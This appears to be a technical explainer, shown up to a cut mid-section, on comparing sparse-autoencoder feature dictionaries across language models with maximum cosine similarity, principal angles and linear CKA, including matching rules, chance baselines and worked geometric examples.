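# Comparing learned feature dictionaries across models with cosine similarity, principal angles and linear CKA: what each measure can and cannot show

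## What a feature dictionary is and what it means to compare two

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set, called the SAE's dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as Python code or a harmful request.

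Researchers often compare two dictionaries to find out whether they contain the same features. The dictionaries may come from one model, from a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), or from two models trained separately. If separately trained models arrive at the same internal representations, an explanation worked out on one should help with the next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the claim that models share representations strong universality. They find less support for it than for the weaker claim that models share algorithms, and they note that the evidence for it usually comes from similarity scores.

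Three scores for comparing feature dictionaries are maximum cosine similarity, principal angles and linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), a study of small add-on weights used for fine-tuning, reports all three. They measure different things and can give conflicting results for the same pair of dictionaries.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes an activation for every token, a list of d numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a d-dimensional activation space. SAE researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the vector to which each layer adds its output. d is 512 in Pythia-70m, a small research model, and 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

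The single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more than d features, some must overlap. Measuring how far an activation points along one feature's direction then also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is present, which is called interference.

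Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the features' strengths exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore works only when few features are present at once.

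In high dimensions the overlap can be slight. The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap, measured as absolute cosine, between any two vectors in a set of unit vectors. It is 0.5 for the three directions in the plane and about 0.015 for 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several meanings can arise for other reasons, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

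### The sparse autoencoder

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design. An encoder turns an activation x into a list z of F numbers, the code:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = D z + b_dec

Here D is a matrix with d rows and F columns, and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. A latent is one unit of the SAE. It consists of a row of encoder weights, which determines when the latent is active, and a decoder direction. The decoder direction of latent i is column i of D. The latent adds this vector, scaled by its activation z_i, to the reconstruction.

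Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large set of activations. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The other is the sum of the entries of z multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes most of them to zero. Without a further constraint the SAE could lower this penalty cheaply, by shrinking the code and lengthening the decoder directions to match. Researchers therefore hold every decoder direction at length one. Some designs drop the penalty altogether: a TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero.

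F is larger than d because of superposition. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, a dictionary with only d directions cannot give each feature its own. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses an SAE with 65,536 latents, sixteen per dimension, on Llama 3.1 8B. Such a dictionary is overcomplete, so more than one weighted sum of its directions can produce the same activation. Requiring sparsity narrows the options but does not guarantee that two training runs will learn the same directions.

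### Dead latents

Some latents, called dead latents, never activate on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many networks. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

They traced most of the difference to the average activation. Suppose one of the d numbers is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent whose encoder weight on that number starts at +0.01 receives about +10 from it on every input and is always on, while a latent whose weight starts at −0.01 receives about −10 and never turns on. A latent that never activates gets no training signal through its encoder, so it tends to stay dead. Subtracting the average activation beforehand cut the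 share of latents dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

Dead latents matter for comparisons because each one still has a decoder direction. In a plain SAE, the reconstruction never includes that direction, so training leaves it roughly at its random starting value. A score computed from decoder directions alone counts dead latents the same as live ones. Simon and colleagues calculate that in a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead, at most 9,600 represent anything.

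### Four meanings of "the same features"

Two dictionaries can agree in four ways, some of which are linked. Dictionaries with the same directions always span the same subspace, but two dictionaries can span the same subspace without sharing any directions.

- They can contain the same directions, so that each latent has a counterpart that adds the same vector. Maximum cosine similarity addresses this: it takes a decoder direction and finds its highest cosine with any direction in the other dictionary.
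- They can span the same subspace, meaning that weighted sums of either set of directions reach the same points. Principal angles address this, and all of them are zero when the two subspaces coincide.
- They can give the same pattern of similarity between inputs. If two sentences lie close together in one representation and far from a third, the same holds in the other. Linear CKA addresses this with a score from 0 to 1.
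- Their latents can fire on the same inputs and have the same effect on the model's output. None of the three measures tests for this.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats an SAE feature as a pair of encoder and decoder weights, since the encoder controls when the latent is active and the decoder controls what it adds. Comparing only decoder directions therefore doesn't show whether two features are active on the same inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a latent in a TopK SAE can have the right decoder direction but almost never be active, because its encoder output is rarely among the k largest.

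Matching latents across dictionaries by their effects is also difficult, because even a single latent often has no one consistent effect. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents, each in many contexts where it was active, and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. Few latents shifted the scores in a consistent direction.

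The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) separates measures of internal activations from measures of outputs and treats each as a partial view. Maximum cosine similarity, principal angles and linear CKA all belong to the first group.

### Whether the two dictionaries share coordinates

Cosine similarity multiplies two directions entry by entry, so it is meaningful only if each entry represents the same thing in both activation spaces. The same is true of principal angles. Whether this condition holds depends on where the dictionaries came from.

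Two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model use exactly the same coordinates, so any difference between them comes from the SAEs or the data used to train them.

A fine-tuned model roughly shares the coordinates of the base model it started from. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Switching from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that generates text by diffusion, except at the deepest layer tested.

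The set of active latents changed much more. Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens on which the base and chat activations differed most, which made up 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either was between 0.1 and 0.5. The dictionary still fitted the chat model's activations, but many of the active latents were different. Selecting the most divergent tokens makes the shift look larger than it would be on average text.

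We have no reason to expect independently trained models to share coordinates. A simple transformer block computes W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is a nonlinear function. Let Q be any rotation of the activation space. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that replacing x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out rotates the block's output by Q. Since QᵀQ is the identity, the nonlinear function still receives W_in QᵀQx = W_in x. If we apply the rotation in every block, and in the weights at the model's input and output, all the model's internal coordinates change but its behaviour stays the same.

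The argument holds only if rotation doesn't affect the normalisation step. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses such rotations to compress language models, explains that RMSNorm qualifies because it only divides an activation by its length. LayerNorm does not qualify, because it also subtracts the mean of the d numbers, which singles out one direction. Although no axis is special in principle, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that special axes do emerge in practice, which earlier work attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm.

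McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random starting weights. An SAE from one copy reconstructed another copy's later-layer activations less accurately than guessing the average activation would. McCann then computed a Procrustes rotation, the rotation or reflection that best maps one model's activations onto another's for the same inputs. Once this rotation had aligned the two models' coordinates, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from "no rotation" was 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give 32.00.

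The recovery is good evidence that the coordinates differ by something close to a rotation, but weaker evidence about individual features. In a much smaller model that McCann also studied, an SAE explained 94–98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, compared with 98–99% for rotated activations. An SAE can evidently score well on activations that match the real ones only in mean and covariance.

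The cosine between two models' decoder directions is undefined if the vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred SAE weights between such models with a learned affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift. Linear CKA compares activations without such a map. It requires only that both models process the same inputs, and rotating the activations does not change its value.

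### An example in the plane

For example, two dictionaries might each contain three unit vectors in a two-dimensional activation space, using the same coordinates. Dictionary A has directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Dictionary B has directions at 30, 90 and 150 degrees, so B is A rotated by 30 degrees, and they share no directions.

Each direction in either dictionary is 30 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other, so every maximum cosine similarity is cos 30° = 0.866. A researcher who counts a feature as shared when its best cosine exceeds 0.7 would report that all the features are shared. Unrelated directions can easily be this close in a plane, but in thousands of dimensions they are close to perpendicular.

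The principal angles are all zero because each dictionary spans the whole plane. The same is true in higher dimensions for any two dictionaries that each span their full activation space, as overcomplete dictionaries normally do.

If linear CKA is computed on the decoder matrices instead of activations, the score depends on each dictionary D only through the matrix DDᵀ. For A, the squared horizontal components sum to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, the squared vertical components also sum to 1.5, and the cross terms cancel. For B, the horizontal sum is 0.75 + 0 + 0.75 = 1.5, the vertical sum is also 1.5, and the cross terms again cancel. Both matrices equal 1.5 times the identity, so CKA is exactly 1. Shi and colleagues show more generally that F unit vectors in d dimensions whose total overlap is as small as possible always have DDᵀ equal to F/d times the identity. Any two such dictionaries therefore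 get a CKA of 1, whatever their directions. This version of the score also doesn't measure which inputs resemble each other, because the rows of a decoder matrix are coordinates of the activation space rather than inputs.

The two dictionaries' codes differ, however. With the offsets set to zero, dictionary A rebuilds an activation of length one at 60 degrees with one latent at strength 1. Dictionary B needs two latents, at 30 and 90 degrees, each at strength 0.577. Because latent activations cannot be negative, B can exactly rebuild only activations between 30 and 150 degrees. For an activation at 0 degrees, B's closest reconstruction has an error of half the activation's length.

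## Maximum cosine similarity between decoder directions

In the example in the plane, each direction in dictionary A had a cosine of 0.866 with its nearest neighbour in dictionary B. That number is a maximum cosine similarity. More generally, let a_1, ..., a_F be the decoder directions of one dictionary and b_1, ..., b_G those of another, all of length one and all in the same coordinates. The score of latent i in the first dictionary is

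s_i = max over j of (a_i · b_j)

For vectors of length one, the dot product a_i · b_j is the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 1 means the other dictionary contains exactly the same direction.

Two common summaries of the F scores are their average, called the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), and the fraction of latents whose score reaches a threshold, usually 0.7. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) compute this fraction after pairing the latents one to one and call it the shared feature ratio.

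A threshold of 0.7 is fairly loose. It allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, and since 0.7² = 0.49, about half of one direction's squared length can be perpendicular to the other direction. Two directions can also both match a third at this threshold and still be perpendicular to each other. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) links latents in neighbouring layers by best match and joins the links into long chains. The directions at the two ends of such a chain can be very different even if every link has high cosine similarity.

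The average can also be far from almost every latent's score. *Research update sparse autoencoder features are bimodal* scored a dictionary of 1,024 latents against one of 8,192, both trained on a 128-dimensional layer of a small transformer. The scores fell into two clusters, one near 0.3 and one near 1, which a histogram shows but an average does not.

### From known features to pairs of dictionaries

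According to *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge defined MMCS in 2022 and first used it to compare a learned dictionary with a true one. They made artificial activations by adding up a few known directions at a time, trained an SAE on them, and found the learned direction closest to each known one. They had to take the maximum because an SAE learns its latents in no particular order. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* reproduces the results on artificial data and notes that the original method struggled on real models.

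Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compared a learned dictionary with a second learned dictionary, often a larger one. They reasoned that an SAE can go wrong in many ways, so two SAEs with different starting weights are unlikely to make the same mistake. This is plausible for mistakes that come from the random starting weights, but it fails for mistakes that come from the method, such as merging two features that nearly always occur together, because both SAEs will tend to make them. A high score between two learned dictionaries is therefore evidence that a direction is reproducible, but only indirect evidence that the model uses it.

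### Rules for pairing latents

Several latents can have the same best match. Suppose dictionary A has four latents that all have a cosine of 0.95 with b_1, and dictionary B consists of b_1 and three latents that resemble nothing in A. All four latents in A then have a close match in B, with a mean maximum cosine of 0.95, but only one of the four latents in B has a close match in A.

The two directions of comparison don't even produce equally many scores if the dictionaries differ in size. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2, which gives 768 scores one way and 1,536 the other. Laptev and colleagues accept many-to-one matches on purpose, but a researcher who wants to count shared features needs a stricter rule. Several are in use:

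- **Mutual nearest neighbours.** A pair counts if each latent is the other's best match and their cosine reaches the threshold.
- **Greedy matching.** The researcher takes the pair with the highest cosine, sets both latents aside, and repeats until no remaining pair reaches the threshold.
- **Hungarian matching.** The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine. For unit vectors this is also the pairing with the smallest total squared distance, because ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2(a · b).
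- **Maximum-cardinality matching.** This is the one-to-one pairing with the largest possible number of pairs that reach the threshold.
- **Exclusive matching.** A pair counts only if neither latent has any other partner above the threshold.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports the plain best-match rate together with mutual and greedy matching, at thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses maximum-cardinality and exclusive matching. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) propose PW-MCC, a score based on one-to-one assignment, and argue that researchers should report such consistency alongside an SAE's reconstruction and sparsity.

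Apart from ties, four of these rules and the plain best-match rate always rank in the same order, from lowest to highest: exclusive matching, mutual nearest neighbours, greedy matching, maximum-cardinality matching and plain best match. An exclusive pair consists of mutual nearest neighbours because neither latent has another candidate. Greedy matching finds every pair of mutual nearest neighbours because neither latent has a higher-cosine partner to be matched with first. Maximum-cardinality matching finds at least as many pairs as greedy matching, by definition. Any latent with a partner above the threshold also has a best match above it.

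Hungarian matching doesn't always fit this order, because it maximises the total cosine rather than the number of pairs above a threshold. For example, suppose A has directions in a plane at 0 and 87 degrees, and B has directions at 46 and 133 degrees. The directions at 87 and 46 degrees are mutual nearest neighbours, with a cosine of 0.75. Pairing them would force a match between the directions at 0 and 133 degrees, whose cosine is −0.68. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs 0 with 46 degrees and 87 with 133 degrees, each with a cosine of 0.695. At a threshold of 0.7, mutual matching therefore finds one shared feature and Hungarian matching finds none.

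Peng and colleagues point out that lowering the threshold can reduce the number of exclusive pairs, because more latents gain a competing partner, but can never reduce the maximum-cardinality count. Several different pairings can reach that maximum, however. When Peng and colleagues counted latents with a partner in every one of several larger dictionaries, the answer could depend on which pairing their software returned, so they fixed its tie-breaking.

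For dictionaries of equal size, the choice of matching rule has made little difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160m, and the average best-match cosine was only slightly higher than the average Hungarian cosine. Where a latent's best-match cosine was higher, its best match was already paired with another latent under Hungarian matching. Peng and colleagues found shared fractions of 26–59% between SAEs trained on different data with maximum-cardinality matching, and 25–57% with exclusive matching. The rule matters more when one dictionary is much wider than the other. If A has 1,536 latents and B has 768, a one-to-one rule can pair at most half of A.

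### What changes the score

Maximum cosine similarity stays the same if we reorder the latents of either dictionary, multiply a decoder direction by a positive number, or apply the same rotation to both dictionaries. Scaling has no effect because the cosine depends only on direction.

If two models store identical features in differently rotated coordinates, as McCann's retrained copies of Pythia-70m roughly did, the maximum cosine similarities between their decoder directions can fall to the level seen between unrelated dictionaries. A mismatch in dimensions can rule out a comparison even within one model. Laptev and colleagues could not match Gemma 2 2B's published attention SAEs, which work in 2,048 dimensions, with its residual-stream SAEs, which work in 2,304.

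Rescaling individual coordinates also changes cosines, even if both dictionaries get the same rescaling. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71, but multiplying the first coordinate of each by 10 raises it to 0.995. Many researchers rescale activations before training. *PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, divides each of the 128 numbers in a layer by its own standard deviation. Cosines computed after such a step can differ from those in the network's original coordinates, and two SAEs trained with different rescaling need a common scale before comparison.

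If two directions are identical, reversing one changes their cosine similarity from 1 to −1. The sign is meaningful for SAEs because latent activations cannot be negative, so latents with opposite decoder directions always push the reconstruction in opposite directions. Principal components, the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, have arbitrary signs. Peng and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of the cosine for principal components but not for SAEs.

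Maximum cosine similarity takes little compute because it needs no text and no run of the model. But it ignores the encoder, so two latents with similar directions can be active on different words. Peng and colleagues examined one such latent in a dictionary of 2,048 latents for a Google text-embedding model. Its direction was almost the same as that of a wider dictionary's latent for words beginning with "a", but it was active on every word beginning with "ah" and only 24% of those beginning with "ab". To exclude such cases, *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) counts two latents as shared only if their activations across tokens also have a correlation of at least 0.7.

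The mean also doesn't depend on how often or how strongly a latent is active. A latent that is active on one token in a million counts as much as one that is active on one token in ten. Dead latents can therefore lower the mean a lot. If 70% of a dictionary's latents are dead and have random directions that score 0.14, while the live ones all have perfect matches, the mean is 0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.40.

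Dead latents can also raise the score. If two SAEs start from the same random weights and the same latents die in both, those latents will match almost perfectly. Excluding dead latents from both dictionaries avoids both problems.

### The score of unrelated dictionaries

The values of 0.14 for random directions and 0.3 for the lower cluster are what one would expect by chance. Let b be a fixed unit vector and a be a random unit vector in d dimensions, with all directions equally likely. In coordinates where b is the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of a. The squares of a's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768.

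The best match is the largest of G such cosines. If P(x) is the probability that one cosine is at most x, the probability that all G of them are at most x is P(x)^G, and *Research update sparse autoencoder features are bimodal* derives the distribution of the best match from this. In high dimensions a single cosine is close to normally distributed, and the largest of G normal values is roughly √(2 ln G) standard deviations above the mean. This gives

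chance level ≈ √(2 ln G / d)

With G = 16,384, ln G is 9.70, and √(2 ln G) is 4.41. Multiplying by 0.036 gives 0.159. This is somewhat too high, because the approximation becomes accurate only for extremely large G. A standard correction subtracts

(ln ln G + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln G))

which is 0.55 here. That leaves 3.86 standard deviations, or 0.139. This is the most likely value of the best match, and its average is slightly higher, at 0.143. The chance level is therefore about 0.14.

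The same calculation for other sizes gives these averages:

| Dimensions (d) | Directions in the other dictionary (G) | Standard deviation of one cosine | Average best cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,192 | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| 768 | 131,072 | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.016 | 0.07 |

In 768 dimensions, the chance baseline for MMCS is 0.14, even though the average cosine of a single random pair is zero. The best-match cosine of an unrelated latent has a standard deviation of only about 0.01, so an MMCS of 0.2 is much too high to be chance if the directions are evenly spread. It is still far below what we would expect from two dictionaries with the same features, since a cosine of 0.2 is an angle of 78 degrees.

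For the small transformer, with 8,192 directions in 128 dimensions, the formula gives a most likely best match of 0.32, close to the lower of the two clusters. *Research update sparse autoencoder features are bimodal* also generated random dictionaries of the same sizes, and the histogram of their scores was nearly identical to that of the learned scores below 0.5. Doubling the number of random directions in the larger dictionary to 16,384 made the fit clearly worse, even though it raises the expected average only from 0.33 to 0.34.

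The low-scoring latents matched the larger dictionary no better than random directions would. They could be dead latents, noise, or real features that the larger dictionary lacks, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

Chance affects the average maximum cosine far more than it affects the number of features above a threshold such as 0.7. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is more than 19 standard deviations from zero, so directions drawn uniformly at random will essentially never reach it.

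The baseline has to follow the same pairing rule as the result. A one-to-one rule usually lowers the random average a little, because some latents' best matches are paired with other latents. Taking absolute values raises it, because a direction can then also match one that points the opposite way. Patil and colleagues run Hungarian matching on two random dictionaries of the same size as their own and report that average next to the real one. Their dictionaries have 512 directions in 128 dimensions, for which best match without the one-to-one rule would give 0.27 by chance.

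### Why evenly spread random directions are not enough

The calculation so far assumes decoder directions are spread evenly over the space, but those of trained SAEs are not. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* compared the cosines between directions within a trained dictionary with those between random vectors. The cosines within trained dictionaries were slightly higher overall, with more extreme values.

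Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured the unevenness of 40 published matrices. Of these, 24 were SAE decoders and 16 were output matrices from the layers of a language model. They normalised all columns to length one and computed a leverage for each direction:

h_i = d_iᵀ (D Dᵀ)⁻¹ d_i

Here d_i is column i of the matrix D. Leverage is low for a direction in a crowded part of the space and high for one in a sparsely filled part. The F leverages always add up to d, so their average is d/F whatever the dictionary contains. To measure how unequal they are, the authors use the ratio

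R = d / (F(F − d)) × (Σ 1/h_i − F)

which equals 1 if every leverage is the same and is larger otherwise.

The control for each matrix was a set of random directions with the same F and d, because the average leverage depends only on the dictionary's shape. R was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for the controls and between 1.0055 and 1.2018 for the 40 published matrices. R varied more with layer depth than with dictionary width. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at the last layer sampled.

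Training an SAE could cause this unevenness whatever the data. A test of this possibility used SAEs that EleutherAI, a research group, had trained by the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M and on a copy of that model with random weights. On the random copy, R was between 1.0038 and 1.0065, lower than on the trained model at all ten layers. The unevenness therefore seems to come mainly from what the model has learned, although this test covers only one model.

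R describes a single dictionary, so it doesn't show how much higher two unrelated dictionaries would score. Two SAEs trained on the same activations will probably have directions concentrated in the same parts of the space, which raises their cosines whether or not they share any features. If, as an extreme case, both dictionaries have 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions but all of them lie in the same 100-dimensional subspace, the chance level is that of a 100-dimensional space, 0.38 instead of 0.14. A single shared direction has a similar effect. If every decoder direction has a cosine of 0.3 with some common vector and is otherwise random, the average cosine of an unrelated pair is 0.3² = 0.09 instead of zero.

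A control therefore needs at least the right F and d, but even then it can set the chance level too low. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises the same concern about experiments that add a direction to a model's activations. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the region that activations occupy, while decoder directions lie in that region. The paper therefore uses other live decoder directions from the same SAE as its control.

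To compare dictionaries, one could draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real decoder directions and scale them to length one. These vectors would keep much of the crowding but not the individual features. An SAE trained on a randomly initialised model would be less suitable, because Borobia and colleagues found that such an SAE's directions are spread almost evenly.

For some dictionaries, the highest possible score is also below 1. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs in which each decoder direction has only a few nonzero entries. A direction with s nonzero entries out of d can have a cosine of at most √(s/d) with a direction whose entries all have the same magnitude. With 16 nonzero entries out of 1,024, the limit is 0.125, so the decoder's design keeps the score low even if the two latents stand for the same thing.

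### Features that split or merge

Overcomplete dictionaries are also hard to compare because SAEs of different widths often divide the same concepts differently. One SAE might have a single latent for animals, while a wider one has separate latents for cats and dogs.

If a broad direction m is the normalised sum of k perpendicular, finer unit directions f_1, ..., f_k, its cosine with each of them is 1/√k, because the sum has length √k. The cosine is 0.71 for two finer directions, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent that splits in two still has a match but one that splits in three does not, although the kind of disagreement is the same. At 0.75, neither has a match.

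The result also depends on the pairing rule. Suppose dictionary A contains only m, and B contains only f_1 and f_2. Plain best match counts all three latents as shared, whichever dictionary one starts from, even though f_1 and f_2 are perpendicular and m therefore can't be the same feature as both. A one-to-one rule pairs m with one fine latent and leaves the other unmatched. Exclusive matching finds no pairs, because m has two candidates above the threshold.

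Related features are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular. If every two of the finer directions have cosine c, the cosine of m with each becomes

√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

With k = 3, the maximum cosine similarity reaches 0.7 when c is just under 0.24, so whether a three-way split counts as a match depends on how much the three parts overlap.

Real mixtures are also unequal. Peng and colleagues rewrote latents from small SAEs as weighted sums of directions from an SAE with 131,072 latents. They wrote one latent from the 2,048-latent SAE as 0.85 times the direction for words beginning with "ab" plus 0.36 times the direction for words beginning with "a". If those two directions were perpendicular, the latent would match "ab" with a cosine similarity of 0.85 but miss "a", with a similarity of 0.36. The maximum score would not show that the latent also contains part of the broader feature.

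In other cases the parts are largely unrelated. One latent in the 4,096-latent SAE was active on text about mathematical transforms, the Transformers films and electrical transformers, which the largest SAE represented separately. A mixed latent like this can have a low maximum cosine similarity even if the other dictionary contains all of its parts.

Adding directions to the other dictionary gives a latent more possible matches, so its best cosine can rise but never fall. Some of the increase is due to chance. With random directions in 768 dimensions, the average best cosine rises from 0.14 to 0.16 when the dictionary grows from 16,384 to 131,072 directions. Comparisons across several widths therefore need a separate random baseline for each width.

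In practice, however, researchers train each wider SAE from scratch instead of adding directions to a narrower one, so a particular feature can disappear as width grows. When Peng and colleagues looked for a single latent that detects words beginning with "a", the best one became less accurate as the SAE grew, then more accurate again at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per input as the largest ones. A drop in matches between two widths can therefore come from the sparsity setting rather than a change in what the model represents.

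## Principal angles between feature subspaces

Maximum cosine similarity can miss a latent whose direction exists in the other dictionary only as a weighted sum of several directions. All the weighted sums of a set of directions form a subspace called their span. Principal angles compare two such subspaces.

### Definition and computation

Let U and V be subspaces with p and q dimensions, where p is at most q. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in U and any vector in V. Let u_1 and v_1 be unit vectors that form this angle. The second principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in U perpendicular to u_1 and a vector in V perpendicular to v_1. Each later step looks for the closest pair among vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones:

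cos θ_i = max u · v, with u perpendicular to u_1, ..., u_{i−1} and v perpendicular to v_1, ..., v_{i−1}

The procedure ends after p steps, when U has no directions left, and gives p angles in increasing order. None exceeds 90 degrees, because a subspace that contains v also contains −v.

Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024) prove in *Canonical Correlation Analysis* that each u_i is perpendicular to every v_j except its own partner v_i, so the p angles and the two dimensions completely describe how the subspaces are related. The angles are unique, but the vectors may not be, so we can't read the vectors u_i as features. For example, if U and V coincide, all the angles are zero and any set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans U can serve as the u_i.

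Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, showed how to find all the angles accurately without searching:

1. Put each set of directions in the columns of a matrix, and compute a matrix Q_A whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as the first set. Do the same for Q_B.
2. Multiply them to get M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B, which has p rows and q columns.
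3. Compute the singular values of M. They are the cosines of the principal angles, from the largest cosine to the smallest.

This works because every unit vector in U has the form Q_A y, and every unit vector in V has the form Q_B z, where y and z also have length one. Their dot product is yᵀ M z. The largest singular value of M is the largest value this product can take, and each later singular value is the largest value it can take when y and z must be perpendicular to the earlier choices of y and z, respectively. These maximum values are, by definition, the cosines of the principal angles.

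Cosines are inaccurate for computing tiny angles, because the cosine is almost flat near zero. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) reports that angles below about 10⁻⁸ radians typically had equal cosines in double precision. Björck and Golub compute such angles from their sines instead. This rarely matters for feature dictionaries, where the angles of interest are usually tens of degrees.

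### An example in three dimensions

Suppose dictionary A has the decoder directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and dictionary B has (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and (0.6, −0.48, −0.64). All four are unit vectors, and each dictionary's pair spans a plane.

For A's plane we can use the first two coordinate axes as Q_A. For B's plane we can keep the first direction and add (0.8, −0.36, −0.48), which lies in the same plane and is perpendicular to it. Then

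M = Q_Aᵀ Q_B = [0.6, 0.8; 0.48, −0.36]

The rows of M are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 0.6, so these lengths are its singular values. The principal angles are 0 and 53 degrees.

The zero angle means that the planes share a line, here the line through (1, 0, 0). That vector is one of A's decoder directions. Its maximum cosine similarity with B's directions is only 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 would leave this latent unmatched, even though adding B's two directions, each scaled by 0.833, gives the same vector.

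Step 1 is necessary because decoder directions are rarely perpendicular. If we multiply the two decoder matrices directly, the larger singular value is 1.04, which isn't the cosine of any angle.

### Summarising the list

As *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) notes, no single angle fully describes how two subspaces lie relative to each other in high dimensions. Researchers still want one number, and usually report one of these:

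- **The mean angle.** This is easy to picture but has no simple geometric meaning.
- **The mean squared cosine.** This is the sum of the squared entries of M divided by p. If we pick a random unit vector in U and project it onto V, the projection's squared length has this value on average.
- **The largest angle.** *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) describes it as the worst-case misalignment and uses it as a distance between subspaces of equal dimension.

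These summaries can rank the same pairs differently. Here are three pairs of two-dimensional subspaces:

| Pair | Principal angles | Mean angle | Mean squared cosine | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45°, 70° | 57.5° | 0.31 | 70° |
| 2 | 35°, 90° | 62.5° | 0.34 | 90° |
| 3 | 60°, 60° | 60° | 0.25 | 60° |

Pair 1 is the closest by mean angle, pair 2 by mean squared cosine and pair 3 by largest angle. With hundreds of dimensions, the largest angle is often close to 90 degrees because a single direction without a counterpart in the other subspace can make it that large. Plotting all the angles avoids having to choose a single summary measure.

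When two subspaces have unequal dimensions p < q, the definition gives p angles, but *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (2022) adds q − p angles of 90 degrees for the leftover dimensions. If a two-dimensional subspace lies inside a ten-dimensional one, the mean angle is 0 degrees by the first convention and 72 degrees by the second.

### What leaves the angles unchanged

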